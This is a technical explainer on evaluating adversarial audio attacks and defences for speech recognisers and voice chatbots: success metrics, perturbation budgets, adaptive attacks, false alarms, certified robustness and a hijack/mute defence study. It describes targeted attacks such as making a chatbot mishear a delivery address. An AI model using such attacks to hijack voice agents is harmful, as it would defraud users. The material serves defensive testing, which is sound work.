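The score for a deliberate attack depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who plays a sound to disrupt an ordering line succeeds if the chatbot can't understand anybody. An attacker who wants another person's package delivered to 50 Oak Street needs the recogniser to write "fifty" and get all the other words right.

### Wrong words and chosen words

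An untargeted attack only has to cause errors. Testers compare the transcript with the user's words, and the attack works if the WER rises. A targeted attack aims at a chosen result, so testers compare the transcript with the attacker's phrase, and the attack works if that WER falls. Suppose the user asks for fifteen Oak Street and the attacker wants "please send a package to fifty Oak Street". Here are four possible transcripts:

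| Transcript of the attacked audio | WER against the user's words | WER against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| please send a package to fifty Oak Street | 12.5% | 0% |
| please send a package to Oak Street | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| peas and a cabbage | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| please send a package to fifteen Oak Street | 0% | 12.5% |

The first transcript contains exactly the phrase the attacker wanted, but an untargeted score would rate the attack as weak because only one word is wrong. "Peas and a cabbage" scores well as an untargeted attack, but it would not make the chatbot send a package.

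Averages of untargeted scores also depend on how testers treat very long transcripts. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) caps each WER at 100%, so a few of these transcripts can't dominate the average.

Some targeted attacks have no limit on how much they may change the sound, so they run until the recogniser outputs the attacker's phrase. Their success rate is close to 100% against almost any system, so the SNR at which they succeed is more informative. Shah and Raj tested one such attack on recognisers that used different numerical representations of sound. The WER against the attacker's phrase was 6.6% at an SNR of 21.3 dB with the standard representation, and 0% at 8.6 dB with one modelled on human hearing. The second recogniser is the safer of the two because anyone in the room would hear the noise at 8.6 dB, even though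 WER alone would suggest it is easier to attack. The test used only ten recordings, too few to settle which representation is best.

### What counts as a success

To get an attack success rate, testers turn each attempt into a yes or no:

Attack success rate = attempts that meet the success criterion ÷ all attempts

The criterion can matter as much as the attack. For the four transcripts above, the rate is 25% or 75% depending on the definition:

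| Definition of success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| At least one word of the user's request is wrong | 75% |
| WER against the user's words is at least 50% | 25% |
| The transcript matches the attacker's phrase exactly | 25% |
| WER against the attacker's phrase is at most 20% | 75% |

The last definition counts the fourth transcript, in which the recogniser made no mistake, because the user's request and the attacker's phrase differ by only one word. A loose threshold is safer when the two have nothing in common, as with Olivier and Raj's targets, such as "Really short test string". If the attacker wants to change a house number, testers should check the number itself or, better still, whether the order database now contains a delivery to number 50.

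*IO-RAE* (2026) shows the same effect. It describes a method for altering recordings so that speech recognisers can't transcribe them correctly, and tests the altered audio against seven defences, such as compression and filtering. On one dataset, the attack success rate was 8% to 59% when success meant making the recogniser output a phrase the attacker chose, and 98.5% to 100% when it meant only causing a wrong transcript. The first range is relevant to a company that wants to stop fraudulent orders, and the second to one that needs its phone line to keep working.

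A program can compare transcripts, but someone or something has to judge whether a spoken reply does what the attacker wanted. If the judge makes mistakes, the reported rate changes:

Reported rate = (share of successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

Suppose an attack succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes. The reported success rate is 4.5% plus 4.75%, or about 9%, and more than half of it is judging errors. False positives matter most for a well-defended system, because nearly all attempts against it fail.

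Judging errors can also make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's replies. But the reported success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Researchers also report harmful-compliance rates, the share of harmful requests that a system carries out. These rates depend heavily on the judge's definition of harm.

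### What to report with the rate

Testers have to state the perturbation budget, which limits how much an attack may change the audio. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a 90% success rate was achieved with a faint hiss or with noise so loud that the user would hang up. The budget can be a minimum SNR, as Shah and colleagues use for the attacks in *Speech Robust Bench*, or a limit on the change to each sample, one of the thousands of numbers per second that make up a digital recording.

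Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, used a limit on each sample, with recordings scaled so that the loudest sample is 1. They also added random noise within the same limits, which shows how much of the harm comes from the volume of the change alone. These are the results for a small version of Whisper:

| Largest change to a sample | WER, random noise | WER, attack | Predicted sound quality (PESQ), attack |
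|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 5.3% | 4.64 |
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% | 4.12 |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% | 2.85 |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% | 1.59 |

Random noise had almost no effect on the WER, so the attack's harm comes from the specific pattern of the changes. The quality scores also help in judging how serious an attack is. The 38.5% WER at the smallest limit in the table is probably a more serious weakness than the 95.5% WER, because the recording still sounds nearly normal, while the audio behind the 95.5% result is so degraded that a listener would notice.

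Neither SNR nor PESQ directly measures whether people hear the attack. Olivier and Raj suggest that noise is typically hard to perceive at an SNR above 20 to 25 dB. This is only a rough guide, since most people would notice a busy café behind the speaker at 20 dB. Audibility also depends on pitch, because a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch, an effect called masking. One attack can therefore be much easier to hear than another with the same SNR. The best evidence is a test in which people listen to the original and altered recordings without knowing which is which.

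The rate also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the system's design and all its internal numbers. In a black-box test, the attacker can only send audio and observe the response. An attacker can also prepare the audio on a different system and hope it also works on the target. A high white-box rate shows that a weakness exists, but a caller without inside access may not be able to find it. If the attack was competent, a low white-box rate is more reassuring than a low black-box rate because the white-box test is the hardest for the system.

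The number of attempts can change the rate completely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then:

Chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 calls and a 98% chance in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues use the second figure to criticise a published comparison of two attacks on a text chatbot. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first could choose the best of 392 responses, while the second got only one. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is better. For a phone line, it is useful to know both the success rate per call and the chance of success within as many calls as the company allows before it blocks a number. Calculating the second from the first as above overstates the danger if the attempts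 aren't independent. For example, if a chatbot always responds to a recording in the same way, an attacker gains nothing by replaying one that has failed.

Finally, testers have to say whether the sound travelled through the air. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a paper on systems that recognise speakers by their voices, separates attacks that feed a file directly into the system from those that a loudspeaker plays and a microphone picks up. The room adds echo and noise, which can spoil the attack signal. The realistic test depends on the product. A caller can play a file directly into a phone line, but an attack on a smart speaker normally has to cross a room.

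### What a defence costs

A defence can process the sound before the recogniser receives it, change how developers train the model, or raise an alarm. For the first two kinds, testers need at least three numbers:

Accuracy under attack = attacked requests handled correctly ÷ all attacked requests

Clean cost = accuracy on clean input without the defence − accuracy on clean input with it

Added delay = response time with the defence − response time without it

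Accuracy under attack can be lower than 100% minus the attack success rate, because a defence can block a targeted attack without recovering what the user said. Suppose a user asks for a package to be delivered to "fifteen Oak Street" and an attacker tries to make the chatbot hear "fifty Oak Street". If the defence turns the transcript into gibberish, the attack has failed, but the package still won't be delivered to number 15.

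Olivier and Raj tested a defence that makes several copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, transcribes them all and chooses the most common word at each position. They compared it with MP3 compression, which removes some of the fine detail that attacks rely on. The attack again had no limit on its volume, so a lower SNR means a better defence:

| Defence | WER on clean input | SNR at which the attack succeeded |
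|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Weak noise, recogniser retrained on noise | 11% | 14 dB |
| Strong noise, recogniser retrained on noise | 14% | 8 dB |
| Strong noise, no retraining | 31% | 5 dB |

The last defence forces the attacker to add the most noise, but it makes nearly one error for every three words when nobody is attacking. Few companies would accept that error rate, since almost all calls are not attacks. Retraining keeps most of the protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

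A defence can do more harm than the attack. In tests by Prescott and colleagues, a mild attack raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 to 10.1%. Heavy MP3 compression of the attacked audio damaged the speech further and raised the WER to 17.5%. With Whisper, the same compression roughly halved the WER under attack, so a defence that works for one recogniser may not work for another.

A defence can also reduce errors under attack but increase them when there is no attack. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) tested a defence for programs that distinguish real voices from synthetic ones. It reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the program wrongly rejects real voices as often as it accepts fake ones. The defence lowered this rate from 14.0% to 6.9% under attack but raised it by 1.1 to 3.8 percentage points without an attack, so the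 average over the test conditions did not clearly improve. The study also shows why a defence needs a fresh test after tuning. One version had an error rate of 5.1% under attack, but the researchers had chosen its settings after seeing the test results. With newly trained copies, the rate was 7.4%.

Testers should measure delay separately because callers notice even a short pause. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) describes an attack detector that added about 28.5% to the processing time, but the small images it was tested on took only about half a millisecond each, so the extra time was tiny. Olivier and Raj's voting defence runs the recogniser 16 times for each request. A computer can process the copies together, but the time needed to combine the transcripts grows quickly with the number of copies, and using more than 50 was impractical. For a voice chatbot, testers should report how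 many seconds pass before the reply begins, since a percentage means little without the starting value.

### Attacks that allow for the defence

Many defences look strong only because the attacker in the test doesn't know about them. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, so its changes to the audio still work after the defence has processed it. Without an adaptive test, a company learns only how its system handles attackers who don't know about the defence.

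Prescott and colleagues show that even an adaptive test can mislead. As a defence, they used neural codecs, which are models that compress sound into a limited set of codes and then rebuild it. This may remove the attacker's changes. Against an attack that ignored the codec and had a limit of 0.001 per sample, a codec called EnCodec reduced Whisper's WER from 38.5% to 10.5%. When the researchers then ran a widely used adaptive attack with a higher limit of 0.005, the WER was only 7.1%.

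That result is suspicious, because an attacker who knows about the defence and may change each sample five times as much ought to do at least as well as one who doesn't. The adaptive test used half as many recordings, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. The attack relied on a crude approximation of the codec, and the researchers found that it made little progress towards its goal. When they gave it a better approximation, the WER rose substantially at many codec settings. Medium compression largely lost its apparent advantage as the best compromise between removing the attack and preserving the speech.

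So testers need to check the adaptive attack as well as the defence. They can confirm that the adaptive attack beats one prepared without knowledge of the defence, as *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* does for its defended systems. They can also raise the attack's budget until it succeeds. If the success rate stays low even when the attacker is allowed to drown out the speech, the attack is probably faulty.

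### False alarms when attacks are rare

Instead of correcting the audio, a defence can detect an attack and raise an alarm. It needs two scores:

Detection rate = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks

False alarm rate = ordinary calls flagged ÷ all ordinary calls

A detector can catch every attack by flagging every call, so *MDD* (2025), which describes a detector for speaker recognition systems, measures the detection rate at fixed false alarm rates. *From Pixels to Trajectory* describes detecting even 90% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1% as extremely challenging. Its own detector caught about 96% of two kinds of attack on a varied set of images at the same false alarm rate.

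Suppose a voice detector does about as well, with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and a company receives 100,000 calls, of which 10 are attacks:

| | Attacks | Ordinary calls |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 0 or 1 | about 98,990 |

The detector catches nearly every attack and raises a false alarm on only 1% of ordinary calls. But attacks are so rare that the false alarms vastly outnumber them, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

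Few tests are large enough to measure a very low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary recordings, its true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 300 false alarms in 100,000 calls. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary recordings without a false alarm.

Whether 1,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the chatbot does after an alarm. If it asks "Did you say fifteen?", one caller in a hundred has to answer an extra question, and the company may find the detector worthwhile. If it hangs up, the company loses 1,000 legitimate calls to stop 9 or 10 attacks.

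A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary calls by one percentage point causes about 1,000 extra failed orders per 100,000 calls, so it makes sense only if a successful attack costs far more than a failed order.

### Guarantees from random noise

A test can show only that certain attacks failed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the system's answer. The most widely applicable method is random smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it with normally distributed noise. For a system that assigns an intent, it works like this:

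1. A program makes many copies of the recording and adds different random noise to each. The standard deviation σ sets how strong the noise is.
2. The system classifies every copy.
3. The program returns the label that most copies received.
4. From the size of the majority, it calculates how far an attacker could change the recording without changing the winner.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The guaranteed radius is:

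R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If all the other labels together have probability 1 − pA, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.01 and pA = 0.99, Φ⁻¹ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 0.023.

The guarantee works because a small change to the recording shifts all its noisy copies by the same small amount, and the random noise mostly hides the shift. The votes therefore can't change much. If the winning label starts with 99% of the votes, a change of size 0.01 can reduce its share to 91% at worst. A change of 0.02 can reduce it to 63%, and a change of about 0.023 can reduce it to 50%, where another label could win. The guarantee makes no assumptions about how the classifier works, so it applies to a large neural network as well as a simple one.

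To see how small this radius is, take three seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second, which is 48,000 samples. The radius limits the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the samples. If the speech has a root mean square (RMS) level of 0.05, its total size by the same measure is 0.05 × √48,000, or about 10.95. The ratio in decibels is:

20 × log₁₀ (10.95 ÷ 0.023) ≈ 53 dB

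The guarantee covers only changes at least 53 dB below the speech. The attack on Olivier and Raj's undefended recogniser succeeded with changes 27 dB below the speech, which are about 20 times larger. The defence adds random noise only 14 dB below the speech, so the company has to degrade every call noticeably to get a guarantee against inaudible changes.

Stronger noise would increase the radius but also cause more mistakes. With σ = 0.1, the same 99% majority would give a guarantee at 33 dB, but the added noise would be louder than the speech, so 99% of the copies would be unlikely to agree. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on images using certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed. It was 49% for a radius of 0.5 and 12% for a radius of 3. The noise needed for the larger radius also reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

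A radius means little without the loudness and length of the recording. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, found the same median radius, about 0.008, for one-second spoken keywords and five-second environmental sounds. Relative to the signal, this radius was 84 dB for the keywords and 91 dB for the environmental sounds, and the higher figure is the weaker guarantee. In their strongest test on keywords, the system classified 92.1% of the recordings correctly with some guarantee, and the median guarantee was 66 dB.

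Noise used to guarantee robustness can be added at different stages. Many systems first convert sound into a picture of its frequencies. If the noise is added to that picture, the guarantee covers changes to the picture and can't be directly translated into a limit on changes to the sound. A paper should therefore state what the guarantee covers as well as its size.

### Why labels are easier to guarantee than replies

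Random smoothing needs many noisy copies of a request to produce exactly the same answer. This is realistic for a bank's chatbot with four possible card actions, since nearly all the copies of a clear request may lead to "freeze". But when Olivier and Raj transcribed 100 noisy copies of a sentence, they typically got 100 different transcripts. No transcript has a majority, so the method can't guarantee any of them. The problem is probably worse for free-form replies, because a chatbot can phrase the same good answer in many ways.

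Olivier and Raj offer a weaker guarantee for transcripts. If the transcripts of more than half of the noisy copies stay within a given WER of a sentence, this remains true after any sufficiently small attack. They say such guarantees are very hard to compute in practice because the recogniser must be run thousands of times. The guarantees also share the weakness of WER. A guarantee that the WER stays below 15% would allow "fifty" for "fifteen" in an eight-word sentence, since that single error gives a WER of 12.5%.

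Developers can make free replies easier to guarantee by sorting them into a few categories and taking a vote on the category across the copies. The guarantee then covers only the category. If both "It will go to 15 Oak Street" and "It will go to 50 Oak Street" count as "confirms a delivery", an attacker can change the address without breaking the guarantee. For the delivery service, a vote on the house number would be better.

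### A defence for chatbots that listen while they speak

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, September 2026), a defence study, applies most of these measures to one speech-to-speech agent. The agent is similar to Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time. The agent's microphone is always open, so an attacker can reach it at any point in the conversation.

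Their defence, PALS, trains the agent to respond the same way with and without random noise. They add noise to the sound where masking would hide an attack, and to the agent's internal representation of the sound in proportion to how much that representation naturally varies. After training, the agent runs without added noise, so the defence causes no delay.

The study defines success separately for each kind of attack. A hijack succeeds if the agent gives the reply the attacker chose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judges this by a majority of three verdicts, and its kappa in a check of 200 items was 0.88. A mute attack succeeds if the agent is active in fewer than 5% of the time frames over ten seconds, which a program can measure. This definition counts an agent as muted even if it says one quick word, but not if it stays silent for nine seconds and then answers.

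The attacker knows the agent's internal numbers and the defence, and gets five restarts. The attack budget limits how loud the attack can be relative to the masking threshold, the level below which the user's speech should hide it. At 0 dB the attack just reaches that threshold, and the weakest attacks are 20 dB below it. The table shows results at 0 dB, with every defence facing an adaptive attack. UTMOS predicts how natural people would find the speech on a scale from 1 to 5, and the turn-taking score runs from 0 to 1.

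| Defence | Hijack | Mute | Hijack in simulated rooms | UTMOS, clean | WER, clean | Turn-taking, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 46.3% | 3.91 | 7.4% | 0.71 |
| Noise removal before the agent | 53.7% | 49.2% | 18.9% | 3.84 | 7.9% | 0.70 |
| Training with ordinary random noise | 41.5% | 39.8% | 21.7% | 3.78 | 8.3% | 0.69 |
| Random smoothing of the sound | 28.9% | 26.1% | 15.2% | 3.62 | 9.8% | 0.65 |
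| Training on attacks | 19.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% | 3.70 | 8.9% | 0.69 |
| PALS | 8.3% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 3.82 | 7.7% | 0.70 |

PALS had the lowest success rate for every attack in the table and the smallest increase in WER on clean input. It lengthened training by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 3.4 for training on attacks. A weaker version with a quarter of the noise kept UTMOS at 3.90, but 21.5% of hijacks succeeded against it, so the full version's extra protection came with slightly lower sound quality.

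The mute result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on a judge. Gemini could have wrongly counted some of the remaining 8.3% of hijacks and missed some successful ones. But the success rate for mute attacks fell about eightfold, so Gemini's errors can't explain the whole improvement.

The clean measures cover sound quality, words and timing, but not whether the defended agent still gives appropriate replies or completes tasks. An agent trained to ignore small differences in sound might confuse "fifteen" and "fifty" more often, and a 0.3-point increase in overall WER could hide that. A company would need to check key entities and completed orders before adopting the defence.

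Simulated room acoustics made attacks on the undefended agent much less effective. The hijack rate fell from 91.7% to 46.3% in medium-sized rooms, and to 29.4% when background voices were added. These tests used calculated echo from 120 rooms, and no attack was played through a real loudspeaker.

Shamsaie and Modarressi also calculated certified robustness, but for a different version of the agent, which combines 1,000 noisy copies for each decision and sorts the replies into nine categories. It guaranteed 47% of decisions at a radius of 0.5 in the agent's internal representation. The largest radius that 1,000 copies can establish is 0.616, which corresponds to changes roughly 26 dB below the masking threshold, though this conversion relies on an estimate. Even the weakest attacks in the study were larger, at −20 dB, so the guarantee covers none of them. The faster version that achieved the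 low attack success rates has no guarantee.

The low rates for PALS therefore depend on how good the adaptive attack was. To get past the step where the agent converts sound into codes, the attack used the same kind of crude approximation that made neural codecs look safer than they were in the tests by Prescott and colleagues. It worked well against the undefended agent but could miss weaknesses in the defended one. No one has yet repeated the test with a better approximation, so the hijack rate under a strong attack could be well above 8.3%.

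## How the measures relate and where they come apart

To compute a WER, a tester needs only recordings and correct transcripts. Measuring task success takes a working order system and often thousands of simulated calls. It would be convenient if the cheap measure could replace the expensive one, and the usual argument that it can has three premises:

1. Stress, such as café noise, raises a chatbot's WER.
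2. A higher WER lowers its intent accuracy.
3. A chatbot that gets the intent wrong gives a bad reply.

On this argument, a chatbot is robust if its WER rises little under stress. All three premises are often true, but the conclusion also requires that a given rise in WER always reduces the number of good replies by about the same amount, and that stress does no harm except by raising WER.

### Stress that leaves the words intact

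The first premise holds for loud noise, echo and competing voices. It barely holds for mild noise, where good recognisers transcribe English read aloud almost as well as in silence. It also fails for stress that affects the timing of a call. In the freight negotiations run by Popoca Moran and colleagues, the simulated haulier sometimes said "ok" while the chatbot was talking, as people do to show they are listening. With their default settings, the two cascades stopped talking at almost every such remark and often took it as an answer. The chatbot then registered an agreement in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls, but never with GPT-Live. These counts are small, but WER can't detect this kind of failure, because a transcript that contains "ok" is correct.

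### From words to meaning

Boros, Eckert and colleagues (1996), in *Towards Understanding Spontaneous Speech*, tested the second premise on a telephone service for German train times. They compared word accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER, with concept accuracy. This applies the same formula to the pieces of information the system needs, such as the destination:

Concept accuracy = 1 − (substituted + deleted + inserted concepts) ÷ concepts spoken

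Two of their examples show how far the measures can differ on a single sentence:

| Spoken | Recognised | Word accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No to Bonn | No to Berlin | 75% | 50% |
| I want to go to Berlin | I wonder go to Berlin | 66.7% | 100% |

The first sentence contains two concepts, a rejection and a destination, and the system gets the destination wrong. Both errors in the second sentence affect words the system doesn't need. The 75% figure seems to be a mistake, since one error in three words gives 66.7%. With that correction, the two sentences have the same word accuracy but very different concept accuracy.

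Over 10,114 utterances from real callers, however, the two measures moved together. Boros and colleagues varied how widely the recogniser searched for possible word sequences, which changed its accuracy:

| Word accuracy | 48.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% | 77.5% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 46.7% | 61.9% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 78.5% | 79.8% |

Concept accuracy rose by about 0.9 points for each extra point of word accuracy. Boros and colleagues infer that the recogniser got important words and filler words wrong equally often, and they call word accuracy a suitable indicator only for their own case. All six results come from one recogniser and one program for interpreting its output.

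Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, showed what happens when the mix of errors changes. A recogniser combines the sound with expectations about which words are likely to come next. They compared two sources of these expectations on 469 requests for airline information. One was an ordinary model of word sequences. The other was the model that also interpreted the requests, which had learned, for example, that "from" usually introduces a departure city. They ran the comparison with a commercial recogniser and then with one trained on this kind of speech:

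| Recogniser | Source of expectations | WER | Intent errors | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Word sequences | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Interpretation model | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Specially trained | Word sequences | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Specially trained | Interpretation model | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |

With the commercial recogniser, the interpretation model made nearly 50% more word errors than the ordinary model but misinterpreted fewer requests. It turned "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", which did no harm. The ordinary model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", which lost the name of the airline.

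The advantage for slots almost disappeared with the better recogniser, perhaps because slots depend more on the exact words. The advantage for intents remained, but it was only 11 to 14 of the 469 requests, and the paper reports no test of whether it could be due to chance. Still, the results are compatible with those of Boros and colleagues. Widening the recogniser's search changed the number of errors but apparently not their mix, while the interpretation model moved errors away from the important words.

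### Word errors and language models

A language model can often guess a misheard word from context, so recognition errors might matter less in current chatbots. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, found that this depends on the word. They took 210 written requests that should lead to a tool call or to a decision not to make one, and changed one word at a time. Every request received one change of each kind, so the number of word errors was the same in every row:

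| Role of the changed word | Loss in correct decisions and calls |
|---|---|
| Other unimportant word | 1.4 points |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 points |
| Other detail | 9.5 points |
| Word that signals the intent | 12.4 points |
| Name | 17.1 points |
| Number | 21.9 points |
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 points |

These results are for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3.1 8B showed nearly the same pattern, losing 23.3 points for negations and 3.3 for function words. The absolute sizes of these losses are harder to interpret. Changing a number that belongs in the tool call should make almost every call wrong, yet it turned a correct result into a wrong one for only 51 of the 210 requests. The scoring may have been lenient, or some edits may have changed only how the number was written.

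In the same study, real recognisers with lower WERs did lead to better results. On 594 spoken requests, Whisper, SenseVoice and Paraformer had WERs of 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1%, and the share of correct decisions and calls fell as WER rose, from 74.9% to 73.2% to 71.9%. With correct transcripts, the share was still only 82.3%, so most of the failures would have happened without any recognition errors.

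Wang, Su and Xiong also tested how well different facts about an error predict whether the call fails, using a scale on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The amount and type of word error, together with the length and source of the request, scored 0.62. Adding the distance between embeddings raised the score to 0.68, and adding two further measures of importance and the role of the changed word raised it to 0.78. So even a tester who knows exactly which word changed can't reliably predict what the language model will do.

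Other recent work supports this. *Spoken Function Calling* (2026) identifies misheard names and numbers as the main obstacle to understanding in cascades. In *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025), wav2vec 2.0 had a lower WER than Whisper on audiobooks (2.8% against 4.4%) but a slightly higher error rate after language models had processed the transcripts (26.4% against 25.4%). That one-point difference could be chance, but wav2vec 2.0's lower WER clearly brought no large benefit.

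### What seven cascades can show

*EVA-Bench* provides the strongest recent evidence that recognition affects outcomes. Bogavelli and colleagues measured what share of names, codes and other key entities each of their seven cascades transcribed correctly, and compared this with the share of tasks it completed. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. Cascades that transcribed fewer than 70% of the entities correctly completed 37% of tasks on average, and the others completed 60%. This makes sense because a caller often can't get past the identity check if the system mishears a code.

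Seven systems are too few to estimate precisely how strong the link is in general. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.93 in a sample this small is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.99. We also can't conclude that better transcription caused the extra completions, because the cascades use different language models too, and a developer who picks an excellent recogniser may also pick an excellent language model.

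Two cascades that use Deepgram's Nova-3 recogniser transcribe entities about equally well, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini only 47%. Even the GPT-5.4 cascade went silent in 381 of its 1,065 calls, usually after the caller had said fewer than five words, such as "Yes, that's correct". Accuracy on names and codes doesn't measure that failure. The correlation is also for key entities, so at best it supports using WER indirectly.

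### Across systems and across requests

Two measures can correlate strongly across systems but very weakly across individual requests. Suppose chatbots fail on 20% of the requests they mishear and 10% of the rest. A system that mishears one request in ten then fails on 11% of requests, and a system that mishears half of them fails on 15%. Across many such systems, the correlation between the mishearing rate and the failure rate is 1. But within the system that mishears half its requests, the correlation between mishearing a request and failing on it is only 0.14. Most misheard requests still succeed and some correctly heard ones fail, but averaging over hundreds of requests hides this variation.

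In *PARSA-Bench*, Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave audio models 500 spoken Persian requests with 56 possible intents and also had the models transcribe speech. Across five open models, the correlation between WER and the intent score was −0.99. When they compared the two request by request within each model, the correlation averaged −0.15.

Even the correlation of −0.99 depends on which models are included. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not among the five, had a worse median WER than Qwen3-Omni (40% against 31%) but a much better intent score (0.79 against 0.46). Adding Gemini and GPT-4o to the published scores weakens the correlation to about −0.84, although these two models were tested on only 100 items per task.

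*Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator* (Sanders and Le, 2004) found a similar pattern for task completion in more than 1,700 phone calls to eight travel-planning systems. Completion fell fairly steadily as WER rose when calls were averaged by travel scenario, but across individual calls WER accounted for only 11% to 12% of the variation in completion (a correlation of about −0.34). Even in sets of calls with the same average WER, the systems completed different shares of tasks.

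One of their results counts against the emphasis on key entities. A version of WER that gave extra weight to words such as dates and airline names predicted success no better than plain WER. The two rates rose and fell together, so the weighted version added little information. Callers also tended to correct the important errors. The recognisers in that analysis got about a quarter of all words wrong, so the result may not hold for current ones. The result is still a good reason to check whether entity accuracy predicts outcomes better than WER before relying on it.

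A company choosing a recogniser can therefore reasonably use WER on its own kind of calls as a first filter. But if it searched its records for failed calls by high WER alone, it would miss many of them and pick out many successful calls.

### From misunderstandings to bad outcomes

The callers' corrections are also an exception to the third premise. A chatbot that hears "fifty" and asks "Fifty Oak Street, is that right?" gives a good reply to a request it has misunderstood. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure for this:

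Goal achievement after errors = conversations with a recognition error that reach the goal ÷ all conversations with a recognition error

A chatbot can also fail even when it understands a request. In *τ-Voice*, mishearing was the first serious error in just a third of the reviewed calls that failed only under realistic conditions.

A hypothetical case shows how these steps combine. A chatbot receives 100 requests, and in 20 of them it mishears one word. Five of these errors change the intent, which here includes details such as the house number. The chatbot gives good replies to 90% of the requests it understands. It also gives good replies to 40% of those it misunderstands, for example by asking for confirmation.

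Requests that end well = 0.9 × understood requests + 0.4 × misunderstood requests

Suppose a chatbot mishears 20 of 100 requests, and 5 of those errors change the intent. If 90% of understood requests and 40% of misunderstood ones end well, then 85.5 + 2 = 87.5 requests end well on average. If an attacker chooses the errors so that all 20 change the intent, the average falls to 72 + 8 = 80. If every request has eight words and each misheard request has one wrong word, the word error rate (WER) is 2.5% in both cases.

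Without any mishearing, 90 requests would end well. The natural errors therefore prevent 2.5 good outcomes and the attack prevents 10, four times as many. The number of good outcomes also depends on the rescue rate. If the attacker picks errors so plausible that the chatbot never asks about them, only 72 requests end well. If the chatbot confirms every address and thereby rescues 90% of misunderstandings, 90 requests end well despite the attack, with no change in WER.

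### Why attacks weaken the correlation

If a steady share of the recognition errors caused by natural noise affects important words (one in four in the hypothetical case), the number of misheard requests predicts the number of bad outcomes. An attacker can change that share by targeting particular words, so a relationship measured under natural noise may not hold under attack.

Suppose four levels of noise make a chatbot mishear 10, 20, 30 and 40 of its 100 requests, and a quarter of these errors change the intent. Four targeted attacks make the same chatbot mishear only 5, 10, 15 and 20 requests, but every error changes the intent. The correlation between misheard requests and correctly recognized intents is −1 within each group, but only −0.20 across all eight conditions. The strongest attack changes the intent of 20 requests, and noise would have to make the chatbot mishear 80 requests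 to change as many.

A high WER can also make an attack seem more dangerous than it is. If the transcript is gibberish, WER may be close to 100%, but the chatbot will probably just ask the user to repeat the request.

The results of Wang, Su and Xiong support this reasoning, although they didn't study attacks. Changing a negation did about nine times as much damage as changing a function word, so an attacker who can choose the error has a lot of control over how much damage it does. None of these studies measured the correlation on attacked audio, so it is unclear how much attacks weaken the correlation in real systems.

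### Systems without a transcript

The argument from WER fails at its first step for a speech-to-speech system, because the model doesn't act on a transcript. Popoca Moran and colleagues report a 1.47% WER for GPT-Live, but this presumably describes a separate transcript produced by OpenAI's service, which may differ from what the model understood.

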